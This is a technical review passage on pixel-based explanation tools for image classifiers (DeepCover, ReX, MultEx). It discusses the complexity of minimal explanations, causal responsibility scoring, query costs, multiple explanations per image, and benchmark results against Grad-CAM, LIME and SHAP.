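Sun and colleagues justified their approximation by saying that exact explanations are intractable. They equated finding one with a problem in the theory of causal models that is known to be DP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. A problem in DP combines an NP condition with a co-NP condition. DP-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in DP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

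In 2026, Chockler and colleagues proved a lower complexity class for their own definition, showing that deciding whether a given set of pixels is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because one run of the classifier shows whether the set is sufficient, and any smaller sufficient set is a short proof that it isn't minimal.

The hardness half of the proof starts from a problem already known to be co-NP-complete: deciding whether a logical formula φ is unsatisfiable, meaning no combination of true and false values makes it true. The proof treats each variable as a pixel, visible if true and masked if false, and constructs an artificial classifier. This classifier gives the original label if either φ is true or every pixel is visible, but not both.

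The set of all pixels is then an explanation exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. If φ can never be true, only the full image gets the label, so no pixel can be removed. Conversely, if the full set is an explanation, φ is false on the full image because that image gets the label, and false everywhere else because no partly masked image does.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and a classifier gives the label when a formula φ is true or when both pixels are visible. If φ is "pixel 1 is visible and pixel 2 is not", pixel 1 alone gets the label, so the set {1, 2} is sufficient but not minimal. If φ is the contradiction "pixel 1 is visible and pixel 1 is not", only the full image gets the label, so {1, 2} is an explanation. A fast general method for recognising explanations would therefore also be a fast method for recognising unsatisfiable formulas.

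This construction needs a classifier whose label can appear and disappear erratically as pixels are added. If revealing pixels never removed the label, checking subset-minimality would take one query per pixel, but finding a smallest sufficient set would still be hard. Suppose each pixel represents a junction in a road network, and the classifier gives the label when at least one end of every road is visible. Finding a smallest sufficient set is then the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

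For someone who can only query the classifier, the obstacle does not depend on any unproved conjecture. If the label can change erratically, any untested subset might be sufficient, so certainty requires Zeller's 2ᵏ − 2 tests. All these results concern the worst case, so they do not show how far greedy extraction falls short on a photograph of a ladybug.

### Whether the redundancy is small

Sun and colleagues believe that the subset is very close to minimal, because higher-ranked pixels have a larger effect on the decision. They describe the result as "coinciding with a precise explanation in most cases", but give no measurement of how often this happens. In the six-pixel picture, the pixel with the largest average effect is the redundant one, which shows the weakness of their argument.

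A version of the argument holds under ideal conditions. When masks hide each pixel with probability one half, the squares of the pixels' average effects add up to at most 1, as the discussion of random masks showed. At most 1/d² pixels can therefore have an effect of d or more. If some sufficient set consists only of such pixels, and revealing pixels never destroys the label, greedy extraction stops by the time it has added that whole set, so its output has at most 1/d² pixels. For a set of 500 pixels with effects of 0.03, the limit is 1,111, or about 2.2 times the size of the set.

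That limit assumes the true effects are known, but DeepCover has only noisy estimates of them. Redundancy from noise may well be the larger problem, and the 2020 argument doesn't cover it.

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues describe an experiment as quantifying "the degree of redundancy". They masked pixels from the top of the ranking until the label changed. With DeepCover's ranking, masking at most 2% of the pixels was enough in 60% of the images. This shows that the top-ranked pixels matter to the label when the rest of the image is visible, but not whether the extracted set contains pixels it could do without. In the six-pixel picture, masking pixels 1 and 2 changes the label, while masking any single pixel does not. The ranking therefore gets a perfect result on this test even though a third of the explanation is redundant.

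The successor papers give little more information about how close the explanations come to minimal. Chockler and colleagues call ReX's explanations "very close to minimal on real images", citing an average size of 3% to 5% of the image. But a set covering 4% of an image could still be twice as large as necessary. The range also fits only two of their three networks, since the vision transformer's averages run from 14% to 22%. Kelly and colleagues are more careful and describe ReX's output as approximately minimal but not necessarily the minimum.

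A tool could directly check a finished explanation for unnecessary pixels by masking each one in turn and reporting the share whose removal leaves the label unchanged. This would take little computation, and the queries could run in batches. A low share would still be weak evidence that the explanation is close to minimal, because greedy extraction stops as soon as the original class ranks first, when removing even a small part of the explanation can change the label.

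Results from a related setting suggest that the gap between the subset found and a minimal one can be substantial. Using 49 patches and a 90% confidence threshold, Shitole and colleagues searched over combinations of patches and found a sufficient region of 10 patches or fewer in about 80% of images. Heat maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS yielded one in only about 50%. These rankings differ from DeepCover's, and the patches are coarse, but the comparison shows that a ranking can miss many small sufficient regions.

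The other measurement, in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, is of subset-minimal sets, which have no redundant features but can differ in size. The paper removed features one at a time from 512-number summaries of images. On average, about 354 features remained with the best removal order, and about 434, or 23% more, remained with no particular order. A clean-up pass on DeepCover's output could likewise leave a subset well above the minimum size.

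Sun and colleagues also argue that redundancy might not be a disadvantage, citing a 2017 psychology paper, *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, for the finding that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. That finding gives little support for redundancy in sets of scattered pixels. Redundancy in an ordinary explanation may reinforce the point, whereas including pixel 1 in {1, 2, 3} misleads the user into thinking that it works together with 2 and 3. The argument also conflicts with the paper's main comparison, which treats smaller explanations as better. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and give it as a reason for running further experiments.

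### Several explanations for one image

Even a minimal set can leave out most of what the classifier could have used. The six-pixel picture has four subset-minimal sets, and a user sees at most one of them. Sun and colleagues (2020) wrote that several explanations "do not necessarily provide better insight into the decision process". Two of them later took the opposite view in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023), which argues that showing only one explanation severely limits insight.

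They also work out the maximum number of explanations. No subset-minimal set can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem there are at most as many as there are ways to choose half the pixels. For six pixels the limit is 20, and for 49 patches it is about 63 trillion. An all-green image reaches this limit if the classifier only checks whether at least half of the pixels are green.

Shitole and colleagues counted explanations with a beam search on a 7 by 7 grid. The search starts from the patches a heat map ranks highest. At each step, it extends every current set by one patch, trying each of the 15 highest-ranked patches not yet in the set, and keeps only the combinations with the highest confidence. It continues until sets reach 90% of the original confidence. Two explanations counted as different if they shared no more than one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*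 (2021), a summary of the group's work, reports that about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs had more than one explanation.

This figure depends heavily on the search. When Shitole and colleagues kept three sets at each step, 65% of images had exactly one explanation, and when they kept 15, 59% did. The wider search found only one explanation for 79% of images when explanations could not overlap by sharing patches. They also report averages of about two explanations per image without overlap and five with it, which are hard to reconcile with these percentages. They give two as the most common number for the wider search without overlap, even though 79% of images had one. The averages may cover only some of the images.

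MultEx, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and Kroening built on ReX, replaces the fixed grid with a moving circle they call a searchlight. ReX first ranks the pixels. MultEx then places the circle at random and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the classifier does not give the original label, MultEx expands the circle. If several expansions fail, it returns the circle to its original size and moves it towards an area with higher-ranked pixels. Once the classifier gives the original label, MultEx runs greedy extraction on the pixels inside the circle. After many searches, it keeps the largest collection of explanations whose overlap stays below a chosen limit.

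Restricting extraction to one area makes mixing pieces of separate explanations less likely but still possible. A circle around pixels 1, 2 and 3 would still return all three. Something similar may happen in photographs. Chockler and colleagues show two explanations, from the same ReX ranking, of a bus partly hidden by a person. One is the front tyre and a small piece of the rear tyre, and the other is the rear tyre alone.

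MultEx's authors compared it with the beam search on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, allowing no overlap between explanations. Their counts give these shares:

| Search | Requirement | Images with more than one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 90% of the original confidence | 30% |
| MultEx | 90% of the original confidence and the same top class | 48% |
| MultEx | Same top class only | 92% |

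How often an image has multiple explanations thus depends largely on how an explanation is defined. Without a confidence requirement, nearly every image had several, and the most common number was three. The beam search was better at finding many explanations for one image, with five or more for 84 images at the 90% level, compared with 31 for MultEx. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps the beam search and the 90% requirement but replaces the square patches with superpixels, clusters of similar neighbouring pixels.

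A ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEx found three sufficient sets for that label. Two include part of the racket, and the network gives each about 23% confidence. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, which gets 25%. Someone who saw only one of the first two explanations would conclude that the network had recognised the racket and would miss a likely fault.

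Repeated objects cause a milder version of the problem. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that looks for the smallest region that preserves a network's output. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, it tends to select one or a few strawberries and leave out the rest. The paper calls this "not a limitation" but a consequence of asking for sufficiency. That is correct by definition, but a user could easily infer that hiding the selected strawberries would change the label, when the others would probably preserve it.

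Shitole and colleagues tested whether people make better predictions when they see several explanations. They showed 60 engineering students two partly hidden versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students who saw several sufficient regions, linked in a diagram that also showed how confidence fell as patches were removed, averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those who saw a single heat map averaged 5.4 or 5.3, where guessing would give 5. The task suited the diagrams because it asked about the effect of hiding patches, which the diagrams show. Another group saw several regions without the rest of the diagram and scored significantly lower, so the regions alone were not enough. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, students took 70% longer to use the diagrams than the heat maps,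 and an earlier design without interactive highlighting had not improved their answers.

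## Ranking pixels by causal responsibility instead

Chockler, Kroening and Sun, three of DeepCover's four authors, dropped its statistical score within a year of publishing it. Their replacement still uses mutants, records only whether the label stays the same, and builds the explanation greedily from a ranking of the pixels. But it scores the pixels by responsibility, a measure from the theory of actual causality, and chooses its mutants by searching the image instead of masking pixels at random.

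Chockler and colleagues released the method in March 2021 as a separate tool, CET. Later that year, Chockler, Kroening and Sun added it to DeepCover as DC-Causal, alongside the older ranking, which they labelled DC-SBFL (*Explanations for Occluded Images*, 2021). ReX is a revised version that they developed with David Kelly.

Chockler and colleagues changed the score because of photographs in which something blocks part of the object. A person walking into the scene, or dirt on the lens, can leave two separate pieces of a bus visible. Most ImageNet photographs show the whole object, so tools tuned on them rarely face this case. The researchers found the statistical ranking much less precise on partly blocked images, and complained that most sampling methods "lack rigor". On ordinary photographs, the statistical ranking still did slightly better in their March 2021 test.

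### Two definitions of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern introduced responsibility in 2004 to grade causes. In the election where a candidate needs one vote and gets three, voter A's vote would have decided the result if the other two voters had voted differently. That takes two changes, so A's responsibility is 1/(2 + 1), or one third. A vote that decides the result by itself has a responsibility of 1.

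The 2021 papers apply this to pixels, starting from the full image. A witness set for a pixel is a set of other pixels such that masking any or all of them leaves the label unchanged, but masking all of them along with the pixel changes it. If the smallest witness set has k pixels, the pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A pixel with no witness set gets 0.

The 2026 version starts from the blank image. Chockler and colleagues take an explanation to be a sufficient set of pixels with no smaller sufficient set inside it. They define a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does.

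Two classifiers of a three-pixel picture show the difference:

| The label survives if | Pixel | 2021 responsibility | 2026 responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 is visible, or pixels 2 and 3 both are | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | 2 and 3 (each) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pixel 1 is visible, and so is pixel 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | 2 and 3 (each) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the "or" classifier, pixel 1 is an explanation by itself, so the 2026 definition gives it a responsibility of 1. The 2021 definition gives it 1/2, because masking it in the full picture changes the label only if pixel 2 or 3 is masked too. With the "and" classifier, masking pixel 1 always removes the label, so its 2021 responsibility is 1. Its 2026 responsibility is 1/2, because it produces the label only together with another pixel. The 2021 definition therefore gives high responsibility to pixels that are close to necessary, while the 2026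 definition gives it to pixels that belong to a small sufficient set.

The 2026 definition suits greedy extraction better. If an image has only one minimum sufficient set, the pixels in that set have the highest sufficient responsibility, because every other pixel's smallest explanation is larger. Extraction adds exactly those pixels before stopping, since no smaller set is sufficient.

DeepCover's formulas have no such guarantee. For example, a seven-pixel image might keep its label if pixels 2 and 3 are both visible, or if pixel 1 is visible along with any two of pixels 4 to 7. Averaged over all 128 mutants, keeping pixel 1 raises the survival rate by 0.52, compared with 0.33 for pixel 2 or pixel 3. A statistical ranking therefore puts pixel 1 first and gives the explanation {1, 2, 3}. Sufficient responsibility is 1/2 for pixels 2 and 3 and 1/3 for the rest, so ranking by it gives {2, 3}.

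The guarantee does not hold when there are several minimum sets. In the six-pixel picture used to compare the scoring formulas, every pixel belongs to a two-pixel explanation, so all six have a sufficient responsibility of 1/2. The extracted set then depends on how the program breaks ties, and an order such as 4, 5, 6, 2, 1 produces a set of five pixels even though two are enough. With the statistical formulas, extraction never takes more than three pixels for this picture.

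Neither version of responsibility is practical to compute exactly. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats the 1/(k + 1) form as a general way to score a classifier's input features, and notes that computing it is intractable even when each feature has only two possible values. Chockler and colleagues prove that computing sufficient responsibility is also intractable. ReX therefore starts with a few large rectangles, few enough to try every combination, and computes their responsibility before moving on to smaller ones.

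### How ReX ranks the pixels

With its default settings, ReX proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random.
2. Query the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles, with the others masked.
3. Compute each rectangle's sufficient responsibility, counting rectangles as if they were pixels.
4. Take the surviving combination with the smallest area. Cut each of its rectangles into four and test the pieces, keeping the rectangle's partners visible.
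5. Continue until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Divide each final piece's responsibility equally among its pixels.
7. Start again from a new random cut, for 20 rounds in total, and average the results.
8. Extract an explanation from the averaged ranking.

Four rectangles have 15 combinations, not counting the blank image. One of these is the whole image, whose label ReX already has, so the first cut takes 14 queries.

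The ReX program differs slightly from the published algorithm. According to its *Configuration* guide, it also stops at a search depth of about 10, and during extraction it adds pixels in groups of 10 before each query. Grouping reduces the number of queries, but the set can end up with as many as nine more pixels than if they were added one at a time in the same order. Users can also choose to multiply the maps from different rounds instead of adding them.

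### One cut with invented labels

Suppose ReX cuts a photograph of a bus into rectangles A, B, C and D, and the classifier responds like this:

| Rectangles visible | "Bus" survives | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| One | none | A; B; C; D |
| Two | AC | AB; AD; BC; BD; CD |
| Three | ABC; ACD; BCD | ABD |
| Four | ABCD | none |

Two of the surviving combinations, AC and BCD, are minimal. Rectangles A and C belong to a two-rectangle explanation, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. B and D appear only in the three-rectangle explanation, so each has a responsibility of 1/3.

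ReX then refines the surviving combination with the smallest area. If A covers 20% of the image, B 30%, and C and D 25% each, that combination is AC, at 45%. If the image were instead cut so that A covered 60% and C 15%, AC would cover 75% of the image and BCD only 40%, so ReX would refine BCD even though its rectangles have a lower average responsibility.

A alone does not produce the label, so ReX keeps C visible while refining A. It cuts A into four pieces and tests their combinations. If the classifier still produces the label whenever A3 is visible, A3 gets a responsibility of 1 and the other three pieces get 0. ReX then keeps A visible and cuts up C. If both C1 and C2 must be visible to produce the label, each gets 1/2.

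The weakness here is that each test leaves the whole of the other rectangle visible. A3 is enough when all of C is visible, and C1 and C2 are enough when all of A is visible, but A3, C1 and C2 may not be enough together. Extraction would detect this, because it queries the classifier, but it can only add more pixels from a ranking that is already complete.

The 2026 paper also gives different formulas for responsibility in its text and its pseudocode, which matters to anyone implementing the method. The text uses the new definition and gives each rectangle in a surviving pair a responsibility of 0.5. The pseudocode still uses the 2021 formula, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of masked rectangles. Applied to the invented labels with the conditions in the accompanying text, the 2021 formula gives C a responsibility of 1 and A, B and D 1/2 each, so A no longer ranks above B and D.

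### When important pixels lie in unimportant rectangles

The search assumes that the pixels with the highest responsibility lie in the rectangles with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues state this assumption and name adversarial images as the most likely exception.

In theory, the assumption fails easily, because a rectangle's responsibility depends on the number of rectangles involved, not the number of pixels. In a photograph of a cat, for example, the 300 pixels of the face, all in rectangle B, might be enough for the label "cat", and so might two pixels together in opposite corners, one in A and one in D. By the exact definition, each corner pixel has a responsibility of 1/2 and each face pixel 1/300. At the level of rectangles, B is sufficient alone and gets 1, while A and D are sufficient only together and get 1/2 each. If B is also the surviving combination with the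 smallest area, ReX searches B and finds the face.

Many users would prefer the face as an explanation, so this failure might be an improvement for them. But it matters to someone who wants to know whether two odd pixels are enough for the network to give the same label. This can happen in practice, since Carter and colleagues found scattered sufficient subsets in real networks.

Nobody can test the assumption directly on a photograph, because computing the exact responsibilities is infeasible. The closest evidence comes from images of 4 by 4 pixels, which have only 65,536 possible masks. Chockler and colleagues reported in 2021 that DC-Causal's explanations were optimal in more than 96% of these cases. That is encouraging for the search as a whole, but the search has few chances to miss an important pixel in such a small image.

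An object in the exact centre causes a milder problem. If the label requires a part of the object from each of the four rectangles, all four have the same responsibility, so the partition doesn't show where to look. The algorithm then tries another random partition, which will usually divide the object less evenly.

### How many queries each method needs

ReX's upper limit of about 16 million queries for a 224 by 224 image comes from a general bound of the order 2ˢ × n × N, where s is the number of rectangles per cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. Each cut has at most 2ˢ combinations to test. Each cut adds at least one piece, so dividing the image into n single pixels takes fewer than n cuts. Repeating this for every starting partition multiplies the total by N.

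The argument assumes that ReX refines each rectangle only once. The 2026 pseudocode refines every surviving combination, and the same rectangle can belong to several combinations, each with different other rectangles visible, so the total could exceed the bound. By default ReX avoids this problem by keeping only one combination at a time. According to the guide, keeping all of them may slow the program significantly.

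In practice the number of queries is far lower. If a single rectangle is sufficient after every cut and the cuts are even, seven cuts reduce a 224 by 224 image to pieces of about three pixels. That takes 7 × 14 = 98 queries per partition, or 1,960 for all 20. If the label always requires one piece from each of two rectangles, the total is about 3,640. DeepCover's standard suite has 2,000 mutants, so under favourable conditions the two methods need almost the same number of queries to produce a ranking.

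If the image grows to 448 by 448 pixels, ReX needs one more cut per partition, which adds 280 queries in the simple case. DeepCover with single-pixel masks would need 8,000 mutants instead of 2,000 to keep the same precision.

Extracting the pixel subset takes additional queries in both ReX and DeepCover. ReX adds pixels in groups, so a set of 2,000 pixels takes about 200 queries instead of 2,000. This reduction doesn't depend on ranking pixels by responsibility, and DeepCover's program probably groups pixels too.

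ReX is also easier to run in parallel than DeepCover's feedback rule, because its starting partitions are independent of each other.

### Chance in the masks and chance in the cuts

Random masking needs no assumption about whether the important pixels form a face or are scattered across the background. But its rankings are noisy because 2,000 mutants are far too few for 50,176 individual pixels.

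ReX stops testing a region closely once it finds a smaller one that keeps the label, so most of its queries go where they are useful. Chance affects it in another way, because an unlucky cut can send the search to a different part of the image. For the partly hidden bus, the ranking after one partition was crude. More partitions produced two peaks on either side of the person in the middle, and by 100 partitions the rear tyre dominated the ranking.

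To estimate roughly how stable the ranking is with 20 partitions, suppose 60% of random cuts lead the search to the rear tyre and 40% to the front, and the tyre reached by more searches ranks first. The front tyre would rank first in about 13% of runs and tie in another 12%. With 100 partitions, it would rank first less than 2% of the time. According to the guide, more partitions generally lead to smaller explanations, which is consistent with this estimate. More partitions also make the weaker of two explanations harder to see.

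The better method therefore depends on how the evidence is spread over the image. When the object occupies one or a few compact areas, guided refinement should find a smaller set than random masks do with the same number of queries. Random masks don't exclude thinly spread evidence from the start, but 2,000 of them would rarely be enough to find it.

### Causal theory or search strategy

ReX differs from DeepCover in both its score and its search. Because the 2021 comparison changed both at once, it cannot show which one improved the results on partly hidden objects. The algorithm suggests that the search accounts for most of the improvement.

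In the invented round, DeepCover's counts would have worked almost as well as responsibility. There are 16 mutants, including the blank image, and each rectangle is visible in eight of them. The classifier keeps the label in five of the eight mutants where C is visible, four of the eight for A, and three of the eight for each of B and D. A statistical ranking therefore puts C first, A second, and B and D last. Responsibility gives the same ranking, except that A and C tie for first.

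The default search would not have used this difference, because it chooses the surviving combination with the smallest area, regardless of which rectangles have the highest responsibility. Responsibility is mainly used later, to weight the final pieces, but the size of a piece affects the result far more. A pixel therefore ranks highly mostly because the search kept narrowing in on it. With four rectangles, any nonzero responsibility lies between 1/4 and 1. The published algorithm divides it by the number of pixels in the piece, so an eight-pixel piece with the lowest value contributes about 0.03 to each of its pixels, while a quarter of the image with the highest value contributes 0.00008 to each pixel.

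Several optional settings are also heuristics that don't follow from the definition. A user can weight responsibility by the classifier's confidence, multiply it by the depth of the search, or subtract the responsibility of mutants that lost the label. ReX's code documentation gives a practical rather than causal reason for pruning the search queue, describing it as a way to improve efficiency "and (possibly) result quality".

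Kelly and Chockler ran their own extraction method on pixel rankings from Grad-CAM and LIME, neither of which uses causal theory. Both rankings were good enough to find sufficient sets and complete sets, which are both sufficient and necessary. ReX's sufficient sets were the smallest on average, so its ranking seems better, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its score from that of its search.

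They also prove that causal explanations have a property called input invariance. Shifting all the input values and adjusting the network's first layer to compensate leaves the explanation unchanged, provided that the masking value shifts too. Some other methods lack this property. DeepCover should have it because, like ReX, it depends only on the labels of the mutants.

A direct test would be to score ReX's own mutants with Tarantula, and to score random block masks by responsibility. If the first combination matched ReX, the search would explain ReX's performance. The theory would still provide a precise target, which has the advantage of a guarantee for images with a single minimum set. But ReX only approximates that target, with no bound on the error.

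### Later uses of ReX

ReX's *Background information* page treats all this work as one project and calls the 2020 DeepCover paper "the first paper on ReX". The dozen papers it lists include recent ones on a version for Raman spectroscopy (which identifies substances by how they scatter light), a method for explaining negative tumour diagnoses, and causal attacks on object detectors.

Splitting the input into regions extends easily to three dimensions. *3D ReX* (2025) assigns responsibility to voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, and can extract an approximately minimal set of them. The choice of masking value is unsettled here too. The paper says that what counts as a meaningful way to hide part of a scan is "open to debate" and often depends on the data, task and model.

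*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) uses Boolean formulas instead of images, so every input is either true or false. Its tool, B-ReX, adapts the search to these inputs. In this setting, a program can work out the exact answer, though this takes exponential time in general, and measure how far each tool's output is from it. Results for B-ReX can't confirm that important pixels lie in important rectangles, because tables of true and false values have no equivalent of neighbouring pixels.

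The most elaborate recent use concerns medical images with a negative result, where masking reveals little because there is no tumour to locate. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, ask what small change would make the classifier report a tumour. Most existing methods train a second network to draw the altered image, which makes it hard to tell whether the result reflects the classifier or the second network.

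The method avoids the need for a second network by using images that the classifier already labels positive. ReX computes an explanation for each of these in advance. Given a negative scan, the method finds the most similar positive one and collects the pixel values in its explanation. It then places a small rectangle on the negative scan, centred where the explanation was, and changes the pixel values inside it step by step towards the collected ones until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

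Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scan images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. They used both sufficient and complete explanations, and the complete ones did best when the changes had to be small. With a limit of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, complete explanations changed the label of 85% of the brain scans. With a looser limit of 0.48, they changed the label of 67% of the skin lesion photographs. Networks trained to generate the altered images succeeded more often on skin lesions when larger changes were allowed, but they often altered much of the picture.

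The altered scans are meant for checking the classifier, not for showing what a real tumour would look like. If a tiny, medically meaningless change makes the classifier answer "tumour", that is a fault the method should expose. The method needs varied positive examples to borrow from, and Kelly and colleagues do not yet know whether clinicians find the images useful.

It is also unclear how much the causal part contributes. Only a list of pixel values and a central location carry over from the explanation to the new image, so its shape is lost. Kelly and colleagues compared their method with two image-generating networks and with pasting the explanation in directly. They did not try using values from random pixels inside the same tumour, which would show whether ReX's choice of pixels matters.

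## Judging explanations by size, insertion and deletion

Nobody can look up which pixels a network needed to label a photograph "ladybug". The makers of DeepCover and ReX have therefore relied mostly on measures that need only the classifier and a ranking of the pixels. Four are in common use:

- Size is the share of the image that greedy extraction reveals before the original label returns. Lower is better.
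- The masked share starts from the full image. It is the share of pixels a tool has to mask, in ranked order, before the label changes. Lower is better.
- Insertion adds pixels to a masked image in ranked order until the whole image is visible, and records the classifier's confidence in the original class along the way. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels added. Higher is better.
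- Deletion masks pixels in ranked order until none are left, and takes the same kind of area. Lower is better.

These measures can disagree even about six pixels. In the picture used to compare the scoring formulas, the label survives if pixels 2 and 3 are both visible, or if pixel 1 is visible along with at least one of pixels 4, 5 and 6. Suppose the confidence is 100% when the label survives and 0% when it does not. DeepCover's formulas put pixel 1 first, but a ranking could also start with 2 and 3:

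| Measure | Ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Ranking 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size (lower is better) | 3 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Masked share (lower is better) | 2 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.42 |

No order of these pixels gets the best score on both insertion and deletion. The insertion area is best only when the top two pixels form a sufficient set, such as {2, 3} or {1, 4}. The deletion area is best only when the top two include a pixel from every sufficient set, which is true only of {1, 2} and {1, 3}. In general, a ranking does well on size and insertion if it quickly completes one sufficient set, and on masked share and deletion if it quickly removes a pixel from every one.

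*RISE* introduced the areas under the insertion and deletion curves as a test that doesn't rely on human annotation, since a network might recognise cows by the grass around them. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to the network. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Starting from a blurred image raised the insertion scores of every method tested.

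### DeepCover against SHAP and Extremal

In 2019, Sun and colleagues compared PROTOZOA, the first version of DeepCover, with SHAP on MobileNet and ImageNet photographs. They used PROTOZOA's extraction step for both, so only the pixel ranking differed. SHAP's explanations were much larger and tended to look like low-resolution copies of the photograph. PROTOZOA's ranking also changed more labels when they blackened up to 10% of the pixels, but the gap was much narrower on this test. They attributed the narrower gap to the small number of pixels needed to change a label compared with the number needed to restore one. PROTOZOA's four ranking formulas, used individually, also gave smaller explanations than SHAP, so the difference in size does not depend on choosing the best formula for each image.

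The 2020 paper repeated both measurements on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and more competing methods. One was Extremal, which uses the gradient to search for the region of a given size that best supports the label. DeepCover explained nearly 40% of the images with at most 10% of the pixels, about twice the share for Extremal. Changing the label of 60% of the images required masking 2% of the pixels with DeepCover and 4% with Extremal.

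Those were good results for a black-box tool in 2020, but more than 60% of the images still needed over a tenth of their pixels. The test also probably suited DeepCover better than Extremal, which searches for a smooth region rather than a ranking of individual pixels.

### ReX against eight other tools

Chockler and colleagues published a much larger evaluation in 2026. They ran ReX on a ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNext-Large, a recent convolutional network. They used images from ImageNet, from two collections with outlines drawn by people (VOC2012 and ECSSD), and from a "Photobombing" set, made by placing black patches on ImageNet photographs without changing the label.

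Four of the eight other tools were Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works by masking. The other four trace the output back through the network. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank image. NoiseTunnel smooths the result of Integrated Gradients by adding noise to the image. LRP, which ran only on the ResNet50, passes the output backwards layer by layer. Every tool used its default settings, and ReX's extraction step turned every ranking into a pixel set.

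These are the averages for ImageNet:

| Tool | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Size, ConvNext | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 39.0% | 11.2% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
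| LRP | 27.5% | – | – | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ReX had the smallest average size in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. It came first on insertion in seven of them, which is a good result but does not fully support the statement in the paper's summary that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion. LIME beat it on all four datasets with the vision transformer, and both LIME and Grad-CAM beat it on the Photobombing images with ConvNext.

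Some insertion areas exceed 1 because Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the network's confidence in the full image. The network can be more confident in a partly revealed image than in the full one, since the pixels that count against the label are revealed last. The division makes images comparable, but it also gives those labelled with low confidence more influence on the average. A photograph labelled with 90% confidence can't have an area above 1.11, while one labelled with 10% confidence could in principle have an area close to 10.

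Grad-CAM ranked the pixels almost instantly, the gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds, and LIME and ReX each took about 4. With extraction included, Grad-CAM, a white-box tool, took about 4 seconds and ReX about 6, even though ReX's small sets kept its extraction short.

The evaluation did not include DeepCover, so it can't show whether responsibility ranks pixels better than Tarantula does. The 2020 results can't show this either, because they come from a different network.

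### What else affects the size

ReX's search and greedy extraction both test parts of the image on a masked background, so ReX comes close to searching directly for a small explanation. Grad-CAM computes its map from the full image and has no such advantage. Size is the right test for a user who wants a small sufficient set, but it is weaker evidence that ReX's ranking is more accurate in general.

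ReX's advantage is also much larger when extraction stops at the original label than when the set must be complete and match the original confidence. When Kelly and Chockler required only the label, the pixel sets covered about 4% of the image on average with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. Grad-CAM's ranking gave sets of about 5% on a ResNet50 but 61% on a transformer. Complete sets that matched the original confidence averaged 53% of the image for ReX, 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM. These differences are small given that the sizes varied between images with a standard deviation of nearly 30% of the image.

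The choice of network can affect the results more than the choice of tool. Kelly and colleagues ran ReX with identical settings on 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table below, EVA is a vision transformer designed to scale to a billion parameters, and Inception is an older convolutional design. The accuracies come from the 500 photographs with known labels.

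| Architecture | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0% to 8.1% | 88% to 89% |
| EVA | 5.4% to 7.0% | 89% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% | 87% to 90% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% | 83% to 84% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% | 80% to 84% |

The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total number in both sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. They compared the best network from each of five architectures on photographs that all five classified correctly, and the average coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. In a photograph of a seashell, the set from one ResNet152 shared no pixels with the set from one of the other networks.

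Even the name of an architecture is not enough to predict explanation size. The ResNet50 in the 2026 evaluation needed 3.3% of the image, about a quarter of what the ResNet152 networks needed with the same tool. The two studies used different images and differently trained networks, and either difference could explain the gap. Comparing sizes across papers is therefore of little use unless the papers used the same trained network.

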